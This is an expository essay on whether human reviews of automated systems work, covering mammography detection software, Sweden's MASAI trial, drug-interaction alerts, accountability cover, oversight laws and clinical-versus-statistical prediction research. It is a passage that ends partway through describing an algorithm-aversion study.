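The review step was computer-aided detection, in which software checks a radiologist's reading of a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. After she examines the image, the software marks areas that look suspicious so that she can look again for anything she missed. She then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The Food and Drug Administration approved the first such software in 1998, after it did well on sets of test images. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for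 older people, increased its payment for the software, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

Radiologists could not have learned from experience whether the software helped. Only about five women in every 1,000 screened have a cancer that comes to light within a year, so a radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year sees about ten women with cancer. If the software changed the share of cancers she caught by two percentage points, she would catch one more or one fewer every five years, and she wouldn't know which one. A reliable study of the software's effect on that share would need roughly 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software.

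The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network of mammography registries, could supply numbers of that size. It also solves much of the selective labels problem, because it links mammograms to cancer registries. If a radiologist sends a woman home and another doctor finds a cancer eight months later, the consortium's data include it.

The results are usually given as sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists catch, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly clear. The consortium's early records cover 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted the software in that period. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* (Taylor, Monga and colleagues, 2023) recounts that radiologists were less accurate overall with the software than without it. At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and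 biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but with only 156 cancers after adoption, that increase could easily have been chance.

A larger analysis, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), used more than 1.6 million mammograms from 684,956 women in seven states. Radiologists who used the software again cleared fewer healthy women, and they were no better at finding invasive cancer. The invasive cancers they found were no smaller or at an earlier stage than those found without the software.

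A comparison of digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 addressed the possible objections that the earlier mammograms were on film and that radiologists had not had time to learn how to use the software. Mun, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, cite it as one of the largest assessments of the technology. It included 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, respectively. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

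The gap in sensitivity could be due to chance, so the figures show no gain but don't prove a loss. The results are more worrying for the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. However, this is a subgroup result, and the mammograms weren't assigned at random, so the radiologists may have used the software on harder cases.

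Two things may explain why a second look by software would add so little. On the most optimistic estimate, it would help radiologists find one extra cancer among 1,000 women, but they would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists are also less likely to judge some visible abnormalities suspicious when the software has not marked them.

Radiologists may misjudge what the software's verdict means, too. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, gave 28 radiologists the rate of cancer in a group of women, the accuracy of an imaginary program and its verdict on one mammogram, and asked for the chance that the woman had cancer. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the program flags 95% of those with cancer and 5% of those without, the chance after a positive verdict is just under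 9%:

(0.005 × 0.95) ÷ (0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 0.087

The radiologists' answers were on average 30 percentage points too high across all the combinations in the experiment. The task was artificial because they saw no image, and only three of them specialized in mammography. Overestimating the risk would fit the extra recalls and biopsies in the early records, but not the records of digital mammograms, where radiologists recalled about as many women with the software as without it.

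The evaluations did not reduce the software's use. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2018) tested the hypothesis that use would fall as the evidence accumulated. The researchers surveyed random samples of U.S. mammography facilities and found that 91.4% of those with digital equipment used the software in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016.

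### The part played by payment

The most obvious reason facilities kept using the software is that they earned money from it. By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 per mammogram for it and many private insurers were paying more than $20, which added up to over $400 million a year. About 8,500 facilities in the United States perform some 38.8 million mammograms a year, or about 4,500 each. At those rates, an average facility would receive about $32,000 to $91,000 a year for using the software. Insurers paid for the software, but the facilities decided whether to use it.

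Mun and colleagues trace the extra payment to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms, which they attribute to low fees. If they are right, the payment was partly a way to support breast screening, and dropping the software would have meant losing some of that support. They also point out that other detection software, for which insurers paid nothing extra, mostly stayed in research laboratories.

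The timing and this comparison both suggest that payment did much to spread the software, but other factors contributed. Clinics were replacing film with digital equipment in the same years, and software is much easier to run on digital images. People could also disagree about whether the software helped patients. Radiologists using it on digital mammograms found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 per 1,000 women, against 0.9 without it), a condition in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts. Finding the extra cases is a benefit if early treatment saves lives, but it does harm if many of them would never have caused problems. Doctors generally treat the condition once they find it, so they rarely see what would have happened without treatment, which is another example of the selective labels problem.

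Medicare's billing eventually changed, though not because of the evaluations. Until the end of 2016, facilities billed for the software separately from the mammogram, under its own code. On January 1, 2017, new mammography codes that included the software replaced the separate codes, as the insurer EmblemHealth (2016) notified providers. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), from the American Medical Association's guide to its billing codes, explained that facilities now typically used the software with mammography and that the combined codes reflected the "current standard of care". Payment had helped make the software common, which led to its inclusion in the standard service.

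Medicare did not withdraw the money either. AuntMinnie's *Proposed 2017 MPFS is a mixed bag for radiology*, from a radiology news site, reported that Medicare's proposal would combine the codes without reducing payments. Radiology Business reported a slight increase in the weight that Medicare gives mammography when it sets fees. But the new codes include the software "when performed", according to MLN Matters' *Replacement of Mammography HCPCS Codes, Waiver of Coinsurance and Deductible* (2017), a bulletin for providers. A facility can therefore bill the same code whether or not it uses the software, and since 2017 it has earned nothing extra from Medicare by running it.

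That makes the years after 2017 a better test of how much payment mattered. If payment was the only thing keeping the software in use, facilities should have begun to drop it. The last of the three surveys took place in March 2016, before the change. Taylor and colleagues still called the software ubiquitous in 2023, but their figure for its use also dates from 2016. (They give it as 92% of mammograms, although the survey counted facilities.)

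### A trial that changed the review

Sweden took a different approach to a newer generation of software. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in its screening programme, and the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested whether software could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support.

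In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so the results for those with standard reading show what would have happened to the others without the change. Statistical adjustment could not give the American studies the same assurance.

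The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. These include cancers that the readers missed. The trial was designed to show that AI support was non-inferior, meaning that it did not raise this rate by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just inside the margin, so the trial met its aim, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

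Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez (2026) reports these results alongside the trial's earlier ones in *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the earlier results, radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and the number of readings fell by 44%. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had already shown a difference in detection, but it could still have been due to chance, which suggests how much data it takes to answer such questions.

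These are good results, but the gain in detection needs careful interpretation. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI support, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found during follow-up. Some were probably dangerous cancers that radiologists found years early, and others may never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the trial's measure of sensitivity, which is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses had breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of harmless cancers) as an endpoint.

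American computer-aided detection differed from the Swedish software in use as well as age, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of newer software. The American software gave a single radiologist a second look, whereas the Swedish software was also used to decide which women needed a second radiologist. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. It does show that a screening programme can remove a human check from most of its cases under controlled conditions and find out what happens.

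The finding also covers only one version of one program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the trial with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. With the newer version, more of these cancers would go to two radiologists. That is probably an improvement, but the trial of the older version did not measure the newer one's effect on patients, and software changes before a trial with two years of follow-up can produce results.

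### What a measurement can change

Measurement is most useful when an organization wants to improve a review and doesn't know how. It can show that downward adjustments help while small tweaks waste time, or that most mammograms don't need a second radiologist. In the 2025 analysis, Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure to correct the usual biases in adjusted forecasts made them more accurate, so a company doesn't have to choose between accepting its managers' adjustments and forbidding them.

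Someone still has to decide what counts as a better outcome. At the retailer among the four companies, upward adjustments appeared to double the average percentage error, from 32% to 65%. The forecasters had often been estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand and calling the result a forecast, so the large error was not a sign of incompetence. Their figures were terrible predictions of sales, but nobody knew whether they were good stock levels, because the retailer had never worked out what risk of running out it was willing to accept. The disagreement over ductal carcinoma in situ is harder, since better definitions would not resolve it.

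A measurement also has little effect unless it reaches someone who can change the review and has a reason to. In American breast screening, researchers produced the evidence, facilities chose whether to use the software, and insurers paid. Medicare had a financial reason to act, but Congress had required it to cover the software. The Swedish researchers tested a change that would save radiologists' time in a public screening programme, so their result was presumably easier to welcome. A finding that the new arrangement missed more cancers would have better tested whether the programme would act on evidence.

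The people who run a review may also not want it measured. Fildes and Goodwin recommend that companies hold a post-mortem after every large forecasting error, as part of a programme to improve quality and without blame. Forecasters who expect a comparison with the system's original figures to be used against them can prevent it by not keeping those figures.

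## Accountability cover: how a review protects the people who run it

Accountability cover is the protection from blame that a review gives the people who run it, whether or not it catches errors. It can give a manager a good reason to keep a review she knows is useless. If something goes wrong while the review is running, she can say that the organization checked. If she abolishes the review and something goes wrong a year later, people will ask why she abolished it, and few will care how many errors it used to catch. Accountability cover can keep a review going without extra payments, such as those Medicare made for mammography software, and even if nobody is mistaken about what the review achieves.

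### What the organization gains and what the manager gains

An organization gains from a review if

cost of the review < chance of failure × catch rate × loss from a failure

The chance of failure is the probability that, over a year, the system makes a serious error that will do harm unless somebody catches it. The manager who decides whether to keep the review gains from keeping it if

her personal cost of keeping it < chance of failure × extra blame for having removed it

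The extra blame is how much more she would be blamed for a failure if she had removed the review than if she had kept it. Her inequality doesn't include the catch rate, so the review can be worth keeping for her even if it catches nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer uses software to draft its commercial policies and pays staff £60,000 a year to read every draft. Each year there is a 2% chance that the software makes an error that would cost the insurer £5 million, and the readers would catch one such error in 20. The review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.05 × £5 million = £5,000 a year, so the insurer loses an average of £55,000 a year by keeping it. The readers would have to catch more than 60% of these errors to justify their cost.

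The manager in charge spends a few hours a year on the review, time she values at £500. She believes she would lose a promotion worth £100,000 to her if she abolished the review and a bad policy then went out. At a 2% chance of that happening, her expected loss from abolishing the review is 0.02 × £100,000 = £2,000, four times what it costs her to keep it.

Her inequality is slightly simplified. A failure would probably harm her somewhat even if she had kept the review, and a review that catches errors makes a failure less likely. If the blame for a failure despite the review would cost her £20,000, the readers' 5% catch rate is worth another £20 a year to her. A review that caught more errors would give her more reason to keep it, but the £2,000 is enough by itself.

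She also has little to gain from measuring the catch rate. If she had a report showing it was 5%, people could blame her for relying on the review.

### How often managers protect themselves

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how often they put their own protection first. The paper defines a defensive decision as one in which a manager believes one option is best for the organization but deliberately chooses another for self-protection. In its opening example, which is close to a ceremonial review, managers who have already made up their minds hire a consulting firm so that they can blame it if the plan fails.

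On average, the managers described 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions of the past year as defensive. Four in five reported at least one, and 17% said at least half were defensive. The researchers consider these figures conservative, because people tend to under-report such behaviour and because each level of the hierarchy had to forward the invitation to the next. Heads who expected embarrassing answers may not have passed it on. However, the question asked how many decisions "had a defensive component", a lower bar than choosing a worse option outright, so one in four is only a rough estimate.

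More than a third of the managers' own examples concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and about a fifth concerned giving in to superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague in the team despite being fairly confident that he would damage it, and parts of its service then stalled for 16 months. Most managers did not think that legal consequences mattered much. They were often protecting themselves from an immediate quarrel rather than from blame for a future failure. Abolishing a review can easily start such a quarrel with the people who run it. Because the quarrel is almost certain and a failure may never happen, the quarrel may influence a manager more than the risk of blame does.

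Managers reported making fewer defensive decisions if their teams responded to failure by looking for causes instead of culprits. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and a survey can't show which came first. To test the direction of cause, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, gave 315 managers in a large organization scenarios that varied in psychological safety and in how authentic the leader was. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes and raise problems without punishment. An authentic leader is, roughly, one who acts openly and consistently on stated values. Managers decided more defensively when both were low. An authentic leader made up for a lack of psychological safety but made no further difference where the team already had it.

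Choices in a scenario have no real consequences, so the experiment is better evidence that blame matters than of how much it matters. The researchers also estimate that defensive decisions cost the organization 10.8% of its annual revenue in missed opportunities, but they call this a first estimate. The more useful finding is that the extra blame in the manager's inequality depends partly on how her superiors behave.

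### Warnings about drug interactions

Prescribing software in hospitals shows how checks can accumulate when nobody wants to be the one who removed them. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it and the patient's other drugs against a list of dangerous combinations. If it finds a match, it interrupts the doctor with a warning, which the doctor can usually dismiss. In this case the software reviews the doctor. Hospital researchers call a dismissed warning an "override", but "dismissal" is clearer here because the doctor rejects the reviewer's objection, whereas in the earlier examples the reviewer rejects the output.

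Doctors dismiss between 49% and 96% of warnings, according to a range that Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) cite in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. At their hospital in Leuven, Belgium, the software issued 38,409 warnings of the most severe grade in two years. Doctors dismissed 88.2% of them, even though they had to type a reason and confirm it with a password each time.

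The doctors who dismissed the warnings were usually right. Pharmacists at the hospital reviewed 14,320 of the dismissals and recommended a change in only 3.2%. Half of the severe warnings concerned two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. The software searched for the second drug up to seven days before and after the first, so it gave a warning even when a doctor was replacing one with the other. In 88 (1.1%) of the anticoagulant dismissals they reviewed, the pharmacists found that the patient really was due to receive both drugs, and the doctors accepted their advice in all 88 cases. A doctor who has correctly dismissed the same warning 90 times could easily dismiss it again when a patient really is due to receive both.

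Researchers call this alert fatigue. It is harder to demonstrate than the high dismissal rates suggest, because a rate of 90% could mean that doctors have stopped reading the warnings, or that they read them and found nine in ten irrelevant. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. Only three reported how often doctors were wrong to dismiss a warning.

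Either way, many of the warnings waste doctors' time, and software companies have been reluctant to remove them. *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012) explains why. The companies' lawyers advise them that a patient harmed by a combination missing from the list might sue. The companies respond with "massively over-inclusive" warnings and contracts that stop hospitals from changing a warning's severity. Their position is like that of the insurer's manager, but more extreme. They lose almost nothing by adding a warning, because it is doctors who have to spend time reading it.

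The long list of warnings that protects the company may also put the doctors at legal risk. The software records every dismissal, and a patient's lawyer could later use that record against the doctor. A doctor who receives more warnings than anyone could read is therefore building up evidence of apparent negligence.

Ridgely and Greenberg think the companies' fear is exaggerated. There was practically no case law on the subject when they wrote. They argue that a shorter list would prevent more injuries because doctors would read the warnings. Fewer injuries, in their view, should mean fewer claims. They had some stake in the answer, since both worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that was helping to draw up such a list for the US government. Their reasoning is plausible, but the lack of cases also means no court has told the companies they can safely shorten their lists.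 And since an extra warning costs a company so little, even a small legal risk is enough reason to keep it. So persuading the companies that the risk is small may change little unless someone also makes unnecessary warnings expensive for them or takes over the decision about what to include.

Removing all the warnings would be a mistake. Ridgely and Greenberg cite a review of ten studies of prescribing software. Five found that the software significantly reduced harm from drugs, four found a reduction that could have been due to chance, and one found no change. In Leuven, 84 of 173 doctors who answered a survey said a warning had led them to change a prescription in the previous three months. Only about a tenth of the hospital's doctors replied, so the true share may be lower.

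The same doctors disagreed about which warnings to keep. Fifty-six of them considered the one about two anticoagulants the least useful, and 53 considered it the most useful. Anyone who proposed deleting it would meet opposition from experienced colleagues, some of whom might remember a patient it had helped.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes how a university hospital in Japan removed two types of alert that together appeared about 13,000 times a month. One told the doctor that a drug was "powerful" and required no action. The other appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, for which the hospital would receive a lower payment. Neither warned about drug interactions. The researchers compared prescribing in the 12 months before and after the removal and concluded that it had not changed significantly.

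The detailed results differed slightly between the two alerts. The share of prescriptions for powerful drugs did not jump when the alert for them disappeared, and it tended to fall afterwards, so the alert had evidently not been holding it down. But the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, more than chance would easily explain, so that alert may have had a small effect. The pandemic disrupted prescribing during the study, which makes both results less certain. The researchers found no patient harmed by the change, though a study of one hospital could easily miss a rare harm.

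The decision was also easy for the people who made it. The hospital's patient safety and information departments jointly chose alerts that they did not consider critical to safety. If a patient had later died, hardly anyone would have blamed the missing note about payment. Deleting a warning about a dangerous drug combination would take more courage, even if doctors dismissed it just as often, because whoever deleted it would be blamed for the next injury from that combination.

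### Who takes the blame instead

When a review protects the people who run it, the blame may fall on the person who performs it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people come to hold a human operator responsible for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

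One of her examples is a review step. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The car also had safety features from its manufacturer that would probably have stopped it in time, but these were off whenever Uber's software was driving.

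The safety driver seems to have been looking down, so she bore some of the blame. But her job was to watch for a rare emergency and react within seconds, and decades of research have shown that people do this badly. Other people had designed that job and decided not to use the car's own braking system.

Elish finds the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had given the operators misleading information about the cooling water, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters.

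Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a computerized radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to its software. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to be blamed after a sudden, highly publicized accident, when people look for a cause before anyone has investigated. She picked her cases to illustrate the idea, so her article can't show how often this happens, and it covers public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

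Her argument suggests that a human check gives managers better cover than an automated one. If an employee had approved the insurer's faulty policy, people could blame the employee, whereas if a second program had approved it, they would ask who had bought the program. The threat of blame may not make the employee more careful. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI in hiring, describes how people feel less responsible for a task they share with an automated system.

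### Rules that require human oversight

Many governments now require a person to oversee the algorithms their agencies use. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policy texts on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, an approach that spread from European data protection law. Fourteen stress that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

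Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released. Explaining the algorithm's advice to users can make things worse by leading them to trust it even when it is wrong.

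He also argues that the policies legitimize flawed algorithms. A promise of human oversight reassures the public about a system that the agency perhaps shouldn't use at all, and shifts blame from the agency's leaders and suppliers to its front-line staff. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

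The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. The doctors in Leuven were also usually right to dismiss the software's warnings. They often had information that the software lacked, for example that the patient was about to stop taking the first drug. London's police officers probably had little information beyond the two faces the software had compared. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but says how much is an open question.

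It is harder to test whether the policies legitimize bad algorithms, because that depends on what governments would have done without the policies. Green's best evidence is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score that is not allowed to change any sentence has no purpose. The promise of human judgement clearly helped to win acceptance for an algorithm that the court itself had doubts about.

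That case doesn't show how common the effect is. Ten of Green's 41 documents concern risk assessment in criminal justice and the Allegheny tool. He selected these because they were controversial, and officials have the most reason to be defensive in such cases. He also doesn't compare governments that require oversight with governments that don't. Without the requirement, some agencies might have given up their algorithms, but others might have used them with no supervision. His evidence shows that officials use human oversight to defend algorithms, but not that more bad algorithms are in use as a result.

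Green proposes requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first publish a report explaining why an algorithm suits the decision. It would also have to provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improves their decisions, preferably from experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, under which city departments need the council's approval before using it.

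Green's proposal would deal with much of the problem. The experiments would estimate how well reviewers catch errors before anyone had a reputation to protect, and the report would make the agency's leaders answerable for choosing the system. But an agency that wants the algorithm might design an experiment that favors it, and staff may behave differently once they are used to the system. Green recommends continued monitoring partly for that reason. A council's approval could also become a new cover, since the agency's leaders could point to the vote after a failure.

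The proposal also places the burden of proof only on the use of algorithms. If an algorithm is untrustworthy, or the decision requires a lot of discretion, Green wants officials to decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. Yet he cites evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately and fairly than public servants do. An agency that compared both arrangements by the same standard would be less likely to keep a poor human process just because it was already in place.

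### When having to answer for a decision helps

Accountability cover exists because people have to answer for failures, but having to answer for them can also make people think harder, so reducing accountability could do harm as well as good. *Over-Accountability*, by the legal scholars Gersen and Stephenson, describes how answering to the public can distort officials' decisions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when accountability reduces errors of judgement, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that oversight by Congress and the courts should in principle prompt more complex thought in the US executive branch, but that having to answer to too many different bodies can cause "analysis paralysis".

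*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) gives examples of both good and bad effects of accountability. In some experiments, people who expected to justify themselves estimated probabilities more accurately and paid more attention to evidence against their own view. In others, they became more defensive, avoided risk or put more effort into failing projects.

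Much of the difference seems to depend on what people know about their audience and whether they have already taken a position. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment testing a model of this. According to the model, uncommitted people who know what their audience thinks simply move towards that view. If they don't know, they try to anticipate objections and so examine their own reasoning. People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they did.

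Ceremonial reviews tend not to meet these conditions. A reviewer usually knows that her employer wants the output approved by the end of the day. Her manager may have set up the review and defended it in several budget meetings, so asking the manager to justify it will probably produce a better defence rather than a better decision.

People also behave differently depending on whether they answer for how they decided or for how things turned out. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which participants made simulated investments on behalf of others. Those who expected to explain how they had decided made fewer selfish choices, while those who expected to explain the outcome took more risks that could benefit themselves at the investor's expense. A manager who answers only for outcomes also has a strong reason to keep a useless review as cover, because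 a disaster can follow even a sensible decision to drop it.

Tetlock and Mellers warn that judging people by their process tends to "ossify into bureaucratic rituals". Checking results can expose this, but people also manipulate results. When Heinz paid managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year, some changed the timing of shipments to produce a steady rise. Tetlock and Mellers therefore discuss combining the two approaches, which seems the most sensible choice for a review.

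An organization could ask reviewers to explain a few of their decisions, chosen at random, to someone whose opinion of the case they don't know. It could then compare some of those decisions with what later happened. Reviewers might also record their own answer before they see the system's, which Green reports can improve decisions. But the research on commitment suggests that a reviewer who has written down an answer may feel obliged to defend it.

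The organization wants the manager to be able to abolish the review, so she needs a different arrangement. The insurer's board could ask every year what share of serious errors the readers catch, and agree in advance that she should end the review if the share is below 60%. Somebody who did not set up the review should supply the figure. If a bad policy went out later, she could show that she had followed a sound procedure that the board had approved. If this reduced the extra blame from £100,000 to £10,000, her expected loss from abolishing the review would be £200 a year, less than the £500 it costs her to keep it.

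## Professional identity and the defence of expert judgement

Even if the insurer's board protected its manager from blame, the people who read the draft policies might still object to ending the review. Suppose they are former underwriters with twenty years' experience, and colleagues see them use that experience only when they read drafts. If a report shows that they catch only 5% of serious errors, they will probably take it as a judgement of themselves rather than of the review. They would then have a reason to reject the report whatever its quality.

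Professional identity here means a person's view of herself as someone with a valuable skill that others recognise. A review step supports that view by letting her use the skill where others can see it, as the forecast meetings did for the pharmaceutical company's product managers.

People can defend their expertise even when they don't fear for their jobs. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, list fear of unemployment and threats to self-image as separate reasons for resisting statistical methods. In their hypothetical example, senior partners in a law firm learn that paralegals can predict an appeal court's opinions as accurately as the partners can, and are unhappy even though their own jobs are safe.

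Overconfidence is a mistake about one's own accuracy. A job guarantee won't correct it, but feedback in principle should, whereas identity gives a person a motive to dispute the feedback. Some people are right to resist a system because they have information it lacks, like the doctors in Leuven who dismissed warnings about a drug that the patient was about to stop taking.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who work with AI in healthcare, finance and management. One radiologist said that "the human is still the gold standard", referring to who makes the final call. But anyone who takes the phrase literally will count every disagreement between the reviewer and the software as the software's mistake, so a record of disagreements could never show that the reviewer was wrong.

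### The dispute over clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists have argued about expert judgement and formulas for most of a century. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Burgess. He made predictions by counting how many of 21 facts about each man were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

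In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of an equation. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus personality scores, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

Paul Meehl's 1954 book collected about 20 comparisons between experts and formulas, and the formula did at least as well in essentially all of them. Meehl practised psychotherapy himself and was not hostile to clinicians. In an address to the Midwestern Psychological Association soon afterwards, he said that clinicians, as human beings like their clients, have powers that almost nothing else can duplicate, but that prediction is a poor place to display them.

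By 1996 Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a formula, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. They counted a study for one side only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and 64 were ties. The eight studies that favoured experts had no obvious feature in common. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and experience made little difference to their accuracy. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. That is modest, but Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

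Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. In 1970 Goldberg used 29 clinicians' diagnoses from a personality test to build a formula imitating each clinician. Every formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it weighed the same facts in the same way each time.

Experts can still be valuable as a source of facts. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, stress Meehl's distinction between gathering data and combining them. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a scale combined 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient. It correctly predicted 90% of full remissions, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff.

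These studies compare an expert's prediction with a formula's, whereas a reviewer sees the system's answer and may change it. The evidence is a good reason to use the formula as the starting point, but it doesn't prove that nobody can improve on the formula's answer.

### What practitioners said in reply

Grove and Meehl answer 17 objections to statistical prediction. Some practitioners saw no conflict because they used both methods, but a dental school can't both admit and reject an applicant when the formula and the committee give different answers. Others said that statistics don't apply to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl reply that a patient who asked how often an operation succeeds would not be satisfied to hear that she was unique. The objection closest to professional identity was that the findings might apply to other clinicians but not to the speaker. Grove and Meehl call this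 "professional narcissism", since hardly any clinician in the studies beat the formula and nobody can claim to be an exception without a track record.

The most serious objection concerns what psychologists call the broken leg. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but then we learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. We should ignore the formula in this case, and an expert who spots many such facts should be able to beat it.

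Grove and Meehl argue that an expert's departures from a formula don't usually help. When the expert and the formula agree, they are equally accurate. If the expert were usually right when they disagree, she would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that she isn't. But Grove and Meehl admit a gap in this argument. Some disagreements come from a real "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula doesn't take into account, and others come from weighing ordinary facts inconsistently. The second kind could outnumber the first, so an expert who overruled the formula only for a clear broken leg might still beat it. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this.

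They also think poor education, rather than wounded pride, is probably the main cause of resistance, because many clinicians had never heard that anyone had compared the two methods. This is an opinion from inside the profession rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason not to assume that everyone who defends a review does so out of wounded pride.

### People give up on an algorithm after seeing it err

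In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people react to a formula's mistakes. In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory used details from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Participants chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model. Before choosing, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither.

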